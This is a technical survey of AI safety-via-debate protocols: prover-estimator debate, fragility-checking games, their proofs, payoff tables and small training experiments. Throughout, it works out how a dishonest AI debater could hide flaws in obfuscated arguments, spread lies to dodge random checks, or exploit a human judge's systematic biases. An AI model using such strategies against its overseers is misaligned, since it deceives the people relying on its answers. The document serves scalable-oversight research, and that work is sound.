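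Experiments with language models offer some evidence against purely competitive debate. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models help a judge find mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. In one version, the models took opposing positions and tried to win. In the other, they supplied missing evidence and acknowledged each other's correct points. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and gave more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms. Across four pairings, collaboration scored 12 to 37 points higher than competition. The competitive debaters often invented evidence or spoke with unjustified confidence.

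But the researchers changed the models' instructions rather than training them on different payoffs. The collaborative version also checked quotations against the source text and skipped the debate if both models agreed at the start. When the competitive version skipped those debates too, it improved but still did worse than the collaborative version.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the players' messages give the judge no information, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. This is a fair warning about relying on zero-sum payoffs, but it does not show that collaboration is better, because the proof compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of collaboration. It also assumes that collaborating players earn more when their messages carry more information about the true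 answer, and a judge who doesn't already know the answer cannot calculate that payoff.

### Shah's objections and Demski's concessions

In the comments on Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the scheme needed to abandon zero-sum payoffs. His argument depends on whether a liar eventually runs out of convincing replies to an honest player.

If the liar eventually runs out of convincing rebuttals, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest player has the last word and wins. An ordinary zero-sum debate therefore already rewards honesty, even if the liar lasts several turns. If the liar never runs out, every statement has a convincing rebuttal, and nothing in the game separates honest statements from dishonest ones. Shah argued that no payment rule based on the judge's reactions could then make honesty the only equilibrium. The 2-point penalty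 would make matters worse, because it would silence a challenger who would have objected in a zero-sum game.

Demski responded that a zero-sum debate gives the second player only a weak reason to be honest. Once the proposer has given the right answer, the challenger can start an endless back-and-forth and hope to have the last word. In his example, the proposer says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the calculation into small steps. The challenger says it is 5, arguing that 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the proposer asks which of its steps is wrong, the challenger says it doesn't know and asks the proposer to find the error in the challenger's argument. If the proposer agrees, the challenger can produce new steps indefinitely. Shah preferred rules that make each player dispute the other's specific claims. He added that if such rules still favoured one side's argument, the judge could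 examine both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

Demski later added a note to his post, conceding that he had not argued much for payoffs that aren't zero-sum. He still thought that convincing lies might exist for every claim yet be harder to find than honest arguments. In that case, training could make players honest before they became good at lying, and a player would then have to learn "the whole art of lying" in a single training step to profit from lying. But if lies are that hard to find, a dishonest player can't keep arguing forever, which largely removes the problem that the 2-point penalty was meant to solve. Demski concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the penalty to help. He also doubted that anyone could easily become confident that lies are harder to find during training.

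The exchange did not affect two of his other reasons for the design. One is that a statement's payoff depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next statement, so developers can train players without rewarding them for planning many turns ahead. Demski saw the same advantage in market making, where arguers earn their payoff by changing a forecast.

The other reason is that both players are supposed to be honest. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they could penalise lying in either player. In a debate between opposing answers, the same penalty could stall training, because one player has to defend a falsehood. Demski's scheme loses this advantage if the challenger must offer an alternative answer before conceding, since a challenger facing a very good answer might then have to lie.

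## Paying the proposer for finding errors in an opponent's probabilities

An obfuscated argument defeats a challenger that has to point out the false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement in prover-estimator debate, a game they introduced in a June 2025 paper. The challenger (the "estimator") only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the proposer (the "prover") earns most of its payoff by showing that these probabilities are wrong.

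### Betting on the direction of an error

The developers first fix two numbers. One is d, the number of times the proposer will split a claim. The other is ρ (rho), which limits how fragile the proposer's arguments may be. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the game then runs as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the challenger states the probability that the answer is yes.
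2. The proposer says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if all the subclaims are true".
3. The challenger states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws true-or-false values for the subclaims from those probabilities and applies the rule. The proposer gains if the result differs from the challenger's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
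5. The proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. After d splits, the proposer makes one last prediction about the direction of the error, and the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

| Stage | Proposer's payoff |
|---|---|
| Start | 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from the challenger's probability matches the proposer's answer, otherwise 0 |
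| Round k, counting down from d to 1 | (1/ρᵏ) · s · (m − p) |
| Final check | s · (t − p) |

Here p is the challenger's probability for the current claim, and s is the proposer's bet, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In each round, m is 1 if the drawn values make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. In the final check, t is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The challenger receives the negative of the proposer's total, so the game is zero-sum.

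In one example, a proposer correctly claims that a change to a program works. It splits this claim into four subclaims, one for each function in the change, and the change works only if all four functions do. With d = 1 and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 at the start, 1/4 in the single round of splitting and 1 in the final check.

Suppose the challenger gives the true claim a probability of only 0.2. The proposer receives 0.2/16 = 0.0125 on average at the start, then says that 0.2 is too low. The challenger must then choose probabilities for the four functions. If these imply a 0.9 chance that the change works, the proposer gains 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 with probability 0.1. Its average gain is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175.

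The challenger can avoid this loss by staying at 0.2, but it must then claim an 80% chance that some function is broken. It is least exposed if it says that at most one function is broken and spreads the 80% evenly, so that each function has a probability of 0.2 of being broken and 0.8 of working. All four functions work, so the proposer can pick any of them and say that 0.8 is too low. Once the judge confirms that the function works, the proposer earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

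| Challenger's probability for the claim | Probability implied by the subclaims | Start | Splitting round | Final check | Proposer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |

In the last three rows the challenger spreads its remaining error as thinly as it can, and it loses the same amount from the lie each time. Splitting turns an error of 0.8 on the main claim into errors of 0.2 on the functions, but the stakes grow by the same factor of 4, so postponing the error doesn't reduce the loss. If all three stakes were 1/16, the honest challenger would still lose 0.0625, but a challenger that stayed at 0.2 would lose only 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.025, so it would do better to lie.

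More generally, if the challenger's first probability is off by e, an honest proposer who always picks the worst-estimated subclaim earns at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + e · (1/ρᵈ − 1/ρᵈ⁺¹)

on average. The challenger pays least when e is zero, so its best reply to an honest proposer is the truth.

### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing on average

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post about the first version of the game, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the programmer may not know where they are any better than the reviewer does.

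Suppose the proposer's answer is wrong. The proposer splits its claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player can work out which. The challenger had to guess in the prime-number trick, but here it can report what it knows. It gives the main claim a probability of 0, says that exactly one subclaim is false, and gives each subclaim a probability of 90% because all ten are equally suspect.

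The proposer earns nothing at the start, because a draw from a probability of 0 never matches its answer. It also earns nothing in the splitting round, because every draw contains one false subclaim and therefore agrees with the 0. In the final check, the proposer can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, which earns the proposer 0.1, and false one time in ten, which loses it 0.9, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

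With q subclaims, the reward for a winning "too low" bet is only 1/q. If the proposer splits the chosen subclaim into q smaller ones and hides the possible flaw again, the reward for a winning bet is 1/q².

The challenger has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If it treated them as independent in this example, ten probabilities of 90% would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, and the proposer could profit by betting that the original probability of 0 was too low.

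The proposer averages zero only because, like the challenger, it doesn't know where the flaw is. If it did, it could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and earn 0.9 every time. When a reader of the blog post asked about this case, Irving replied that the players should be the same model or similar ones, and that the challenger should be able to read the proposer's reasoning or context, so that it knows what the proposer knows. If the proposer is a much stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that the challenger can't defend against.

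Most arguments don't consist of ten equally suspect subclaims. For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the challenger can find probabilities that the proposer can't distinguish from the truth. The proposer's bets then earn almost nothing on average over the questions.

The proof builds these probabilities by repeated correction. Suppose the proposer does well by betting "too low" whenever a subclaim concerns database code. The challenger raises its probabilities for such subclaims and looks for another pattern the proposer could exploit. It continues until no pattern would gain the proposer more than a small amount δ. Each correction moves the probabilities closer to the truth, so the challenger runs out of useful corrections after a number of steps proportional to 2^q/δ².

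Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a small enough program for the challenger exists, but training has to find one by other means.

### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness requires that the proposer can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims change the main conclusion only slightly. Under these conditions, an honest proposer earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, even against a challenger with unlimited computing power.

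Soundness says that for every strategy of the proposer, some challenger can hold its average payoff over all questions to at most

a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where a is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly and η is a margin that the challenger can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 1, a proposer who is always right can earn at least 0.0625. One who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.05 + η against the best challenger.

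Soundness requires neither condition. If the proposer lacks a stable argument for the truth, its payoff falls, but it still cannot gain from a false answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore consider stability necessary for the game to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

Together, the two guarantees limit the proposer's wrong answers in a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the proposer commits first. If each condition holds on all but a share ε of the questions, the proposer answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly, or fewer than 5% when ε = 1%. This bound is an average over questions, so it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A later game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has a guarantee for each question and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

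The players have to reach the equilibrium very closely, though not exactly. With ρ = 4, d = 1 and ε = 1%, the proof requires their payoffs to be less than 0.01/16, or about 0.0006, below the best available. The payoff from a single final check can range from −1 to 1, so training would have to detect a very small difference among very noisy rewards. Each additional round divides the allowed shortfall by four.

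Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training has succeeded from the proposer's average payoff, which stays below a known threshold if the proposer is often wrong. That works only if the challenger plays close to its best reply, because a proposer can also get a high payoff from a weak challenger. For example, if the challenger gives every subclaim a probability of 50%, any proposer that can tell whether the chosen subclaim is true receives 0.5 in the final check, even if its original answer was wrong.

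The challenger's computing cost is also considerable. The proof limits the size of its program to a constant times

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where n is the length of the question and each step may consult the proposer. The exponential term arises because the challenger must describe a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. For fixed q, the cost grows only polynomially, and in this sense the challenger's effort is comparable to the proposer's. But in the example with four functions, a margin of 0.01/16 already gives about 42 billion times n, before the constant. An actual challenger might need far less, since this is an upper limit for the worst case. It does mean that the theorem cannot tell a developer how large a model to train.

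Finally, the theorem assumes the judge's answers are true. In a comment on the blog post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated positive-sounding claims as probable. The proposer writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can steer the game towards claims that the bias affects.

In the four-function example, suppose one faulty function breaks the change, but the proposer describes that function so favourably that the judge would accept it. The proposer then gains in each of three cases. An honest challenger gives the function a probability of 0, and the proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts it. A challenger that predicts the judge's decisions can give all four functions 100%, but it loses 0.25 because this contradicts the 0 it gave the whole change earlier. If it gives the whole change 100% from the start, the proposer receives 0.0625, the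 same as for a right answer.

Irving agreed that this was a serious problem. Debate is only a faster way to reach the conclusion people would reach by checking every branch of the argument, and such a bias could spoil even that conclusion. He hoped other protocols could resist some kinds of systematic error.

### Which true arguments lose

Suppose the challenger's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The July 2026 version calls the argument ρ-stable if the probability these estimates imply for the main claim is then always within ρε of the truth, whatever the challenger assumes about how the subclaims depend on one another.

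The last clause corrects the definition in the first version, from June 2025. That definition assumed that the challenger's probability for each subclaim, given its draws for the earlier ones, was close to the truth. This left out challengers whose errors are correlated.

Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and suppose all three are in fact true. If the challenger gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is 2.8%. But the challenger can instead assign a 5% chance to each of the three cases in which exactly two subclaims are false. Each subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim now has a 15% chance of being false. The corrected definition counts this larger error and gives ρ = 1.5.

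An argument's fragility depends mainly on how many subclaims must fail together to overturn the conclusion. If all ten subclaims must be true, one failure is enough, so a doubt of ε about each can add up to a doubt of 10ε about the conclusion. If nine subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs only a majority, five must fail at once, and the doubt about the conclusion is at most 9ε/5 = 1.8ε. Li and colleagues give the value 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true. The table shows the least an honest proposer can earn if the developers set ρ to match the argument.

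| Rule for combining the subclaims | ρ | Minimum payoff, one split | Minimum payoff, three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine, all nine true | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.095 |
| Majority of many, two thirds true | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| All four must be true | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| All ten must be true | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If ρ is set too low for the argument, the honest proposer loses the guarantee. Suppose the developers choose ρ = 4 and three splits, but the proposer's true argument needs all ten subclaims at every level. A lying challenger can give the main claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one subclaim is false, which gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. It can then give the smaller subclaims 99% each at the second split and 99.9% each at the third. These probabilities are consistent at every step, so the proposer earns nothing until the final check, which pays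 0.001, about a quarter of the 0.0039 that a stable argument would guarantee.

Raising ρ restores the guarantee but makes it smaller. In a proof, every step must be correct. If the proposer splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, ρ is 2 and the honest proposer's guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. Splitting it into 32 parts twice raises ρ to 32 and lowers the guarantee to 1/32³, or about 0.00003.

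Beth Barnes, who with Christiano first reported obfuscated arguments, raised this objection in the comments on the blog post. She was impressed by the technical work but thought the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including step-by-step proofs. The corrected definition permits such arguments, but their payoff shrinks so quickly that long ones are of little use for training.

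Barnes also did not think that the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscation, and the figures in the table support her. An honest proposer who says that a number is prime, and divides the possible factors into ten intervals three times, needs all ten subclaims at every level to be true. Its guaranteed payoff is 0.0001, while the ordinary game with a guessing challenger gave it an advantage of 0.001. The new game prevents the liar from profiting, but it does so by giving the honest proposer almost nothing for the true version of the same argument.

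She would prefer a protocol that takes the players' understanding into account. Mathematicians who know a subject well can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so they could find a flaw in a long proof if it had one. Nobody has comparable insight into the factors of a large number. Prover-estimator debate gives a low payoff to both the long proof and an argument about a large number's factors because both are fragile, even though an honest challenger could search the proof efficiently.

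Proposers may be able to avoid the problem by building their arguments from independent lines of evidence. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest players in her experiments with people could have made their arguments more stable this way. Brown-Cohen and Irving point to the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each judgement at the bottom of an argument has enough independent evidence behind it, a majority vote over that evidence can make the argument stable.

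The items of evidence have to be independent, and the judge can't establish this by checking them one at a time. A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, considers items of evidence that share a source of error. Suppose nine studies each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases. If their errors all come from one shared dataset, all nine are wrong together 1% of the time, and adding more studies that use the dataset doesn't help. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes any number of studies worth at most about 100 independent ones. The theorem assumes independence, so this doesn't refute it, but a proposer can use correlated evidence to make a weak case look strong.

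There is also a tradeoff between stability and computation. A vote over more subclaims can tolerate more failures, but the limit on the challenger's program contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 134 million for nine. A vote over 99 papers is stable if two thirds of them support the claim, but the proof can't handle nearly that many in a single split.

Nobody has measured how often real questions have stable arguments. In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which the players debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the textbook's proof hidden from the judge but not from the players. A dishonest player could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest player would have to argue about which proof is the natural choice for a textbook. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like for such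 a question.

### A first attempt to train the players

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the challenger several times for each update of the proposer during training. The proposer then always learns against something close to the challenger's best reply, as the Stackelberg result assumes. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain option was correct. The proposer split the claim into subclaims, the challenger gave probabilities, and the proposer chose where to continue. At the end, a larger commercial model checked the last claim several times, and a majority vote decided the outcome.

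Both players started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. They updated the challenger after every batch of debates and the proposer after every fifth batch. The proposer's training method also penalised it for diverging from the original model.

Neither player clearly improved. The challenger's Brier score didn't reach some of the worst values seen without training, but it kept fluctuating, and the challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. The larger versions did no better, even though training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days.

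In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next one was not directly related to the first. The challenger gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage. Under the protocol's formula, a proposer that knew whether the last subclaim was true could have earned about 0.5 from such a challenger in every final check, but the proposer in this run did not learn to do so.

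Guan and Hou's conclusion that the failure is structural, and not due to the small scale of their experiment, is stronger than their results support. They write in their abstract that the players settled into strategies that exploited the challenger's weaknesses or conveyed no information, but the proposer barely changed, so it did not learn to exploit anything. With one update every five rounds, the smallest model had only about 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds. Guan and Hou themselves list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and an ordinary debate, but report no final accuracy for either.

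The payoffs differed from those in the theory as well. Guan and Hou trained the challenger to minimise its Brier score against the judge model's labels for the subclaims. In the protocol, the challenger's payoff is the negative of the proposer's, so the challenger loses most from errors that the proposer can find, whereas a Brier score penalises an error equally whether or not the proposer could exploit it. The proposer's reward also followed the protocol only loosely, combining the challenger's errors with a reward for correct final answers.

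This change made the challenger's task easier in one respect, by giving it direct feedback about the subclaims, which would not be available for questions that nobody can check. The challenger's calibration still did not improve steadily, which is some evidence that estimating the truth of freely worded subclaims is hard for models of this size. But noisy labels may also have been responsible, because Guan and Hou found that the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

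The experiment did not test obfuscation, because the debates were kept shallow to save computing time and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou propose starting again with final claims that a program can check exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. They would then select coherent splits, train the challenger on these until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two players adapt to each other. Testing the payoff rule itself would also require returning to the zero-sum formula and to questions where the proposer can build both a stable true argument and an obfuscated false one.

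## Making fragile arguments lose

Prover-estimator debate needs a challenger that can give good probabilities for subclaims, a skill the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment failed to learn. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a game in which neither player states a probability. The challenger measures how fragile the proposer's argument is and, if the argument is sturdy enough, picks one subclaim at random to pursue.

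The players first agree on the number of splits d, a limit ρ on fragility, and a rule for combining subclaims. The game then runs as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question.
2. It splits the question into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the proposer's own conclusion, the proposer loses at once.
3. The challenger calculates the fragility of the conclusion. If it exceeds ρ, the proposer loses at once.
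4. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the last question. The proposer wins if it gave the same answer, and the challenger wins if it didn't.

The proposer also loses if it offers subclaims that wouldn't clearly settle the question even with correct answers.

### How votes and chains hide a lie

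In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. The agent lists two thirds of the papers as meeting this condition. If fewer than or exactly half actually do, at least one sixth of all the papers must be false entries on the list. A challenger that checks one listed paper at random therefore finds a false entry with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

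Now suppose the agent says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false entry would overturn the majority, so the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure. An argument that needs every subclaim to be true has the same weakness.

| Proposer's argument | False entries needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false entry | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers, majority needed | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
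| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 10 of 10 subclaims, all needed | 1 | 10% | 10 |

With ρ = 4, the last two arguments lose before anyone checks a subclaim, whether or not they are true. The prime-number trick with ten intervals therefore also loses. If the developers raised ρ to 10 to allow the trick, the challenger would be no more likely to find the hidden factor than if it guessed.

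### Measuring fragility

The fragility in the table is fractional block sensitivity. Tal introduced it independently of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, according to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016). It is defined using sensitive sets. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing the proposer's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion.

Imagine a liar who chooses a sensitive set at random and lies about exactly those subclaims. It wants to arrange its choices so that no single subclaim is likely to be false. If the best it can do is keep each subclaim's chance of being false at or below 1/4, the fractional block sensitivity is 4. Formally, it is the solution of a linear program, which gives each sensitive set B a weight w_B:

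maximise Σ w_B

subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive set B, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the sets containing i, for every subclaim i.

For example, suppose a claim needs a majority of three subclaims, and the proposer says all three are true. The sensitive sets are the three pairs and the full set. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5. If the weights had to be whole numbers, only one pair could have a weight of 1, because any two pairs overlap. Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues (2026) call this whole-number version ordinary block sensitivity in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*.

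An argument is ρ-stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ at every split. Li and colleagues use a second linear program to decide where the challenger should look. It gives a weight tᵢ to each subclaim:

minimise Σ tᵢ

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every subclaim i, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive set B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The first packs as much weight as possible into the sensitive sets without overloading any subclaim. The second spreads as little weight as possible over the subclaims while still hitting every sensitive set. The two programs are duals, so their totals are equal. The challenger picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

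These probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a bridge is safe if its steel meets the specification and it passed at least two of three load tests, and the proposer says that all four subclaims are true. A liar could pass off an unsafe bridge as safe with one lie about the steel, but would need two lies about the tests. The best weights are 1 for the steel and ½ for each test, a total of 2.5, so the challenger checks the steel 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. The challenger then has a 40% chance of catching either kind of liar. If the challenger checked all four subclaims equally often, the chance of catching a lie about the steel would be only 25%.

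The calculation depends only on the combining rule and the proposer's answers, so the challenger can do it without knowing whether any subclaim is true. It can still be large, since q subclaims have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive sets. A majority vote has a simple solution because all the supporting papers play the same role, but an irregular rule with many subclaims might not have one.

### Why the challenger catches a lie with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ

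Suppose the proposer's current claim is false and the argument for it has passed the fragility test. At least one of the proposer's answers about the subclaims must be wrong, because answering them all correctly would have produced the correct conclusion. Correcting every wrong answer reverses the conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive set.

The weights in that set add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The challenger therefore picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The proposer then has another false claim to defend, and the argument repeats at the next split. After d splits, the proposer has either lost already or is defending a false claim before the judge, with probability at least

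(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ

The proof doesn't require the challenger to find the flaw, so a proposer gains nothing by making it hard to find. The challenger also doesn't have to estimate a probability for every combination of answers, so it can handle a vote over 99 papers.

### From a chance of detection to a payoff

Li and colleagues suggest making detection likely by repeating the game a number of times proportional to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question. They do not calculate penalties or specific numbers of runs, so the arithmetic below goes beyond their paper.

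With ρ = 4 and three splits, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is 1/64, or about 1.6%. In the worst case, a lie survives k independent runs with probability (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. With a fourth split, the guaranteed chance drops to 1/256, and reaching the same 1% threshold takes 1,177 runs.

The judge answers at most one question per run. If each split is a vote over 99 papers, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions, so answering at most 293 questions is a large saving. But if each split has four subclaims that must all be true, there are only 64 final questions. The judge could answer all of them with less than a quarter of the effort and would be certain to find the lie. Random checks are useful only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

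The alternative is to run the game less often and punish a lie more severely. Suppose that an uncaught lie earns the proposer g more than honesty would, and that a caught lie leaves it L worse off than honesty would. With one run, the lie changes its average payoff by at most

(63/64) · g − (1/64) · L

This is negative only if L is more than 63 times g. In general, the loss must be more than ρᵈ − 1 times the gain. Developers can also combine the two methods by treating a proposer as caught if it loses any run.

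| Independent runs | Guaranteed chance of catching the lie | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 10 | 14.6% | 5.9 |
| 45 | 50.8% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 79.3% | 0.26 |
| 293 | 99.0% | 0.01 |

In a contest that awards 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, an honest proposer with a stable argument always wins, so lying cannot increase its reward. Lying can only help in some other way, such as by saving the computation an honest answer would require. With one run, however, lying can still earn as much as 63/64 on average, only 1/64 less than honesty.

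A perfectly rational player would respond to any difference in payment, however small. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) also considers a lazy player, who gives the correct answer only if it pays better by some minimum amount. Larger payments can widen a small gap, but a player must be able to pay its penalty. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) therefore requires the player to put up the money beforehand, so an unlimited penalty, which would deter every lie, would require an unlimited stake.

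Training has a similar difficulty, even though no money is involved. Suppose a model lies in all eight of its attempts at a question, and the challenger catches each lie with probability 1/64. There is an 88% chance that the challenger catches none of them. The model then has no penalised attempt to learn from, however large the penalty is.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

A proposer that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable argument wins every run by telling the truth. Whichever subclaim the challenger chooses, the proposer's answer will be right. A false charge of fragility also fails, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for this proposer, which is a stronger guarantee than the Stackelberg guarantee of prover-estimator debate.

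For the challenger, the claim holds only approximately. If a proposer always hid its lie in the first subclaim, a challenger that always checked the first subclaim would catch it every time and do better than one that followed the prescribed probabilities. But after 293 runs in the example above, a challenger that follows those probabilities catches a wrong answer from any proposer at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy could raise its chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

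The guarantee also applies to each question separately, and not only on average as in prover-estimator debate.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy when the truth is fragile. Suppose there is one split, ρ = 4 and 50 of 99 papers support a claim. A proposer that reports this honestly loses at once. If it instead lists 66 papers as supportive, it passes the fragility test. Sixteen of those entries are false, so one random check exposes the proposer 24% of the time, and the proposer wins the other 76%. It could also argue for the wrong conclusion by listing 66 papers as unsupportive, with 17 false entries, and win 74% of the time. The proposer therefore does best by lying about the evidence and has almost no reason to get the conclusion right. More runs would make both lies fail, but the honest answer would still lose.

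Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is dominant than when it is only part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they report no training experiment. But players may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies players who don't know in advance which arguments will satisfy the judge and have to learn this from one verdict per question. In some of these problems, opposed players can never learn the right answers, while players who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. When honesty is dominant, players don't need to predict their opponent, but they still have to discover what an honest, correct argument looks like.

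### Why another protocol cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They treat the honest challenger and the judge as a single checker, which can see the proposer's entire argument, question the proposer freely, and ask for m human judgements. If the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, then for any checking method, some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion but gives the checker at most an m/ρᵈ chance of noticing.

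The reason is that a liar can spread lies across subclaims, which is what makes an argument fragile. However the checker divides its attention among the subclaims, some sensitive set gets at most 1/ρ of it. The liar can find another such set within each subclaim in the first, so after d splits the final questions reached through these sets get at most 1/ρᵈ of the checker's attention.

A checker that is wrong with probability at most ε, whether the claim is true or false, therefore needs

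m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

human judgements. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1%, it needs at least 63. The random-check game needs 293 for the same reliability, so a better protocol might be a few times cheaper, but it could not avoid the growth with ρᵈ.

This lower bound does not contradict Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result on how little of a debate a judge has to read, because their challenger has unlimited computing power and can find the error itself. In the lower bound, the challenger can learn the truth of the final questions only by asking for human judgements, and every question counts towards the total.

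That assumption excludes challengers with the kind of insight that Barnes attributed to expert mathematicians. Such a challenger would need fewer checks. Li and colleagues also mention using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer, but don't yet have a protocol that does so.

The proof also assumes that the final questions are all different, since one answer would settle identical questions. It treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. Classical interactive proofs get much stronger results by using the internal structure of a computation. Li and colleagues find this implausible for human judgement, since it would amount to reading the code that produces the judgement.

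### When the judge makes mistakes

Both proofs assume that the judge is always right about the final question. If the judge makes even occasional random errors, the rule that a proposer must win every run can reject honest proposers. If the judge errs on 1% of final questions, an honest proposer has only a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs. The developers could instead compare how often proposers lose. An honest proposer would lose about 1% of its runs, while a liar would lose at least 2.5% when ρ = 4 and there are three splits. Telling these two rates apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs.

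*How to Avoid Debate* recommends asking several people, or asking the same question in different words, and taking the majority answer. It also argues that conclusions based on human judgement should survive a few wrong answers, because people make mistakes. In the vote over 99 papers, a proposer that falsely lists 66 supporting papers needs the judge to accept at least 17 false entries to be safe from detection. This margin protects against scattered errors. But if a single misconception would make the judge accept all 17, the proposer can choose those entries to lie about and win every run. A larger panel with the same misconception would not help.

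A blog post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the challenger overrule the judge on a small share ε of questions. The challenger picks these questions using a rule it fixes in advance. If both players have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such share of questions.

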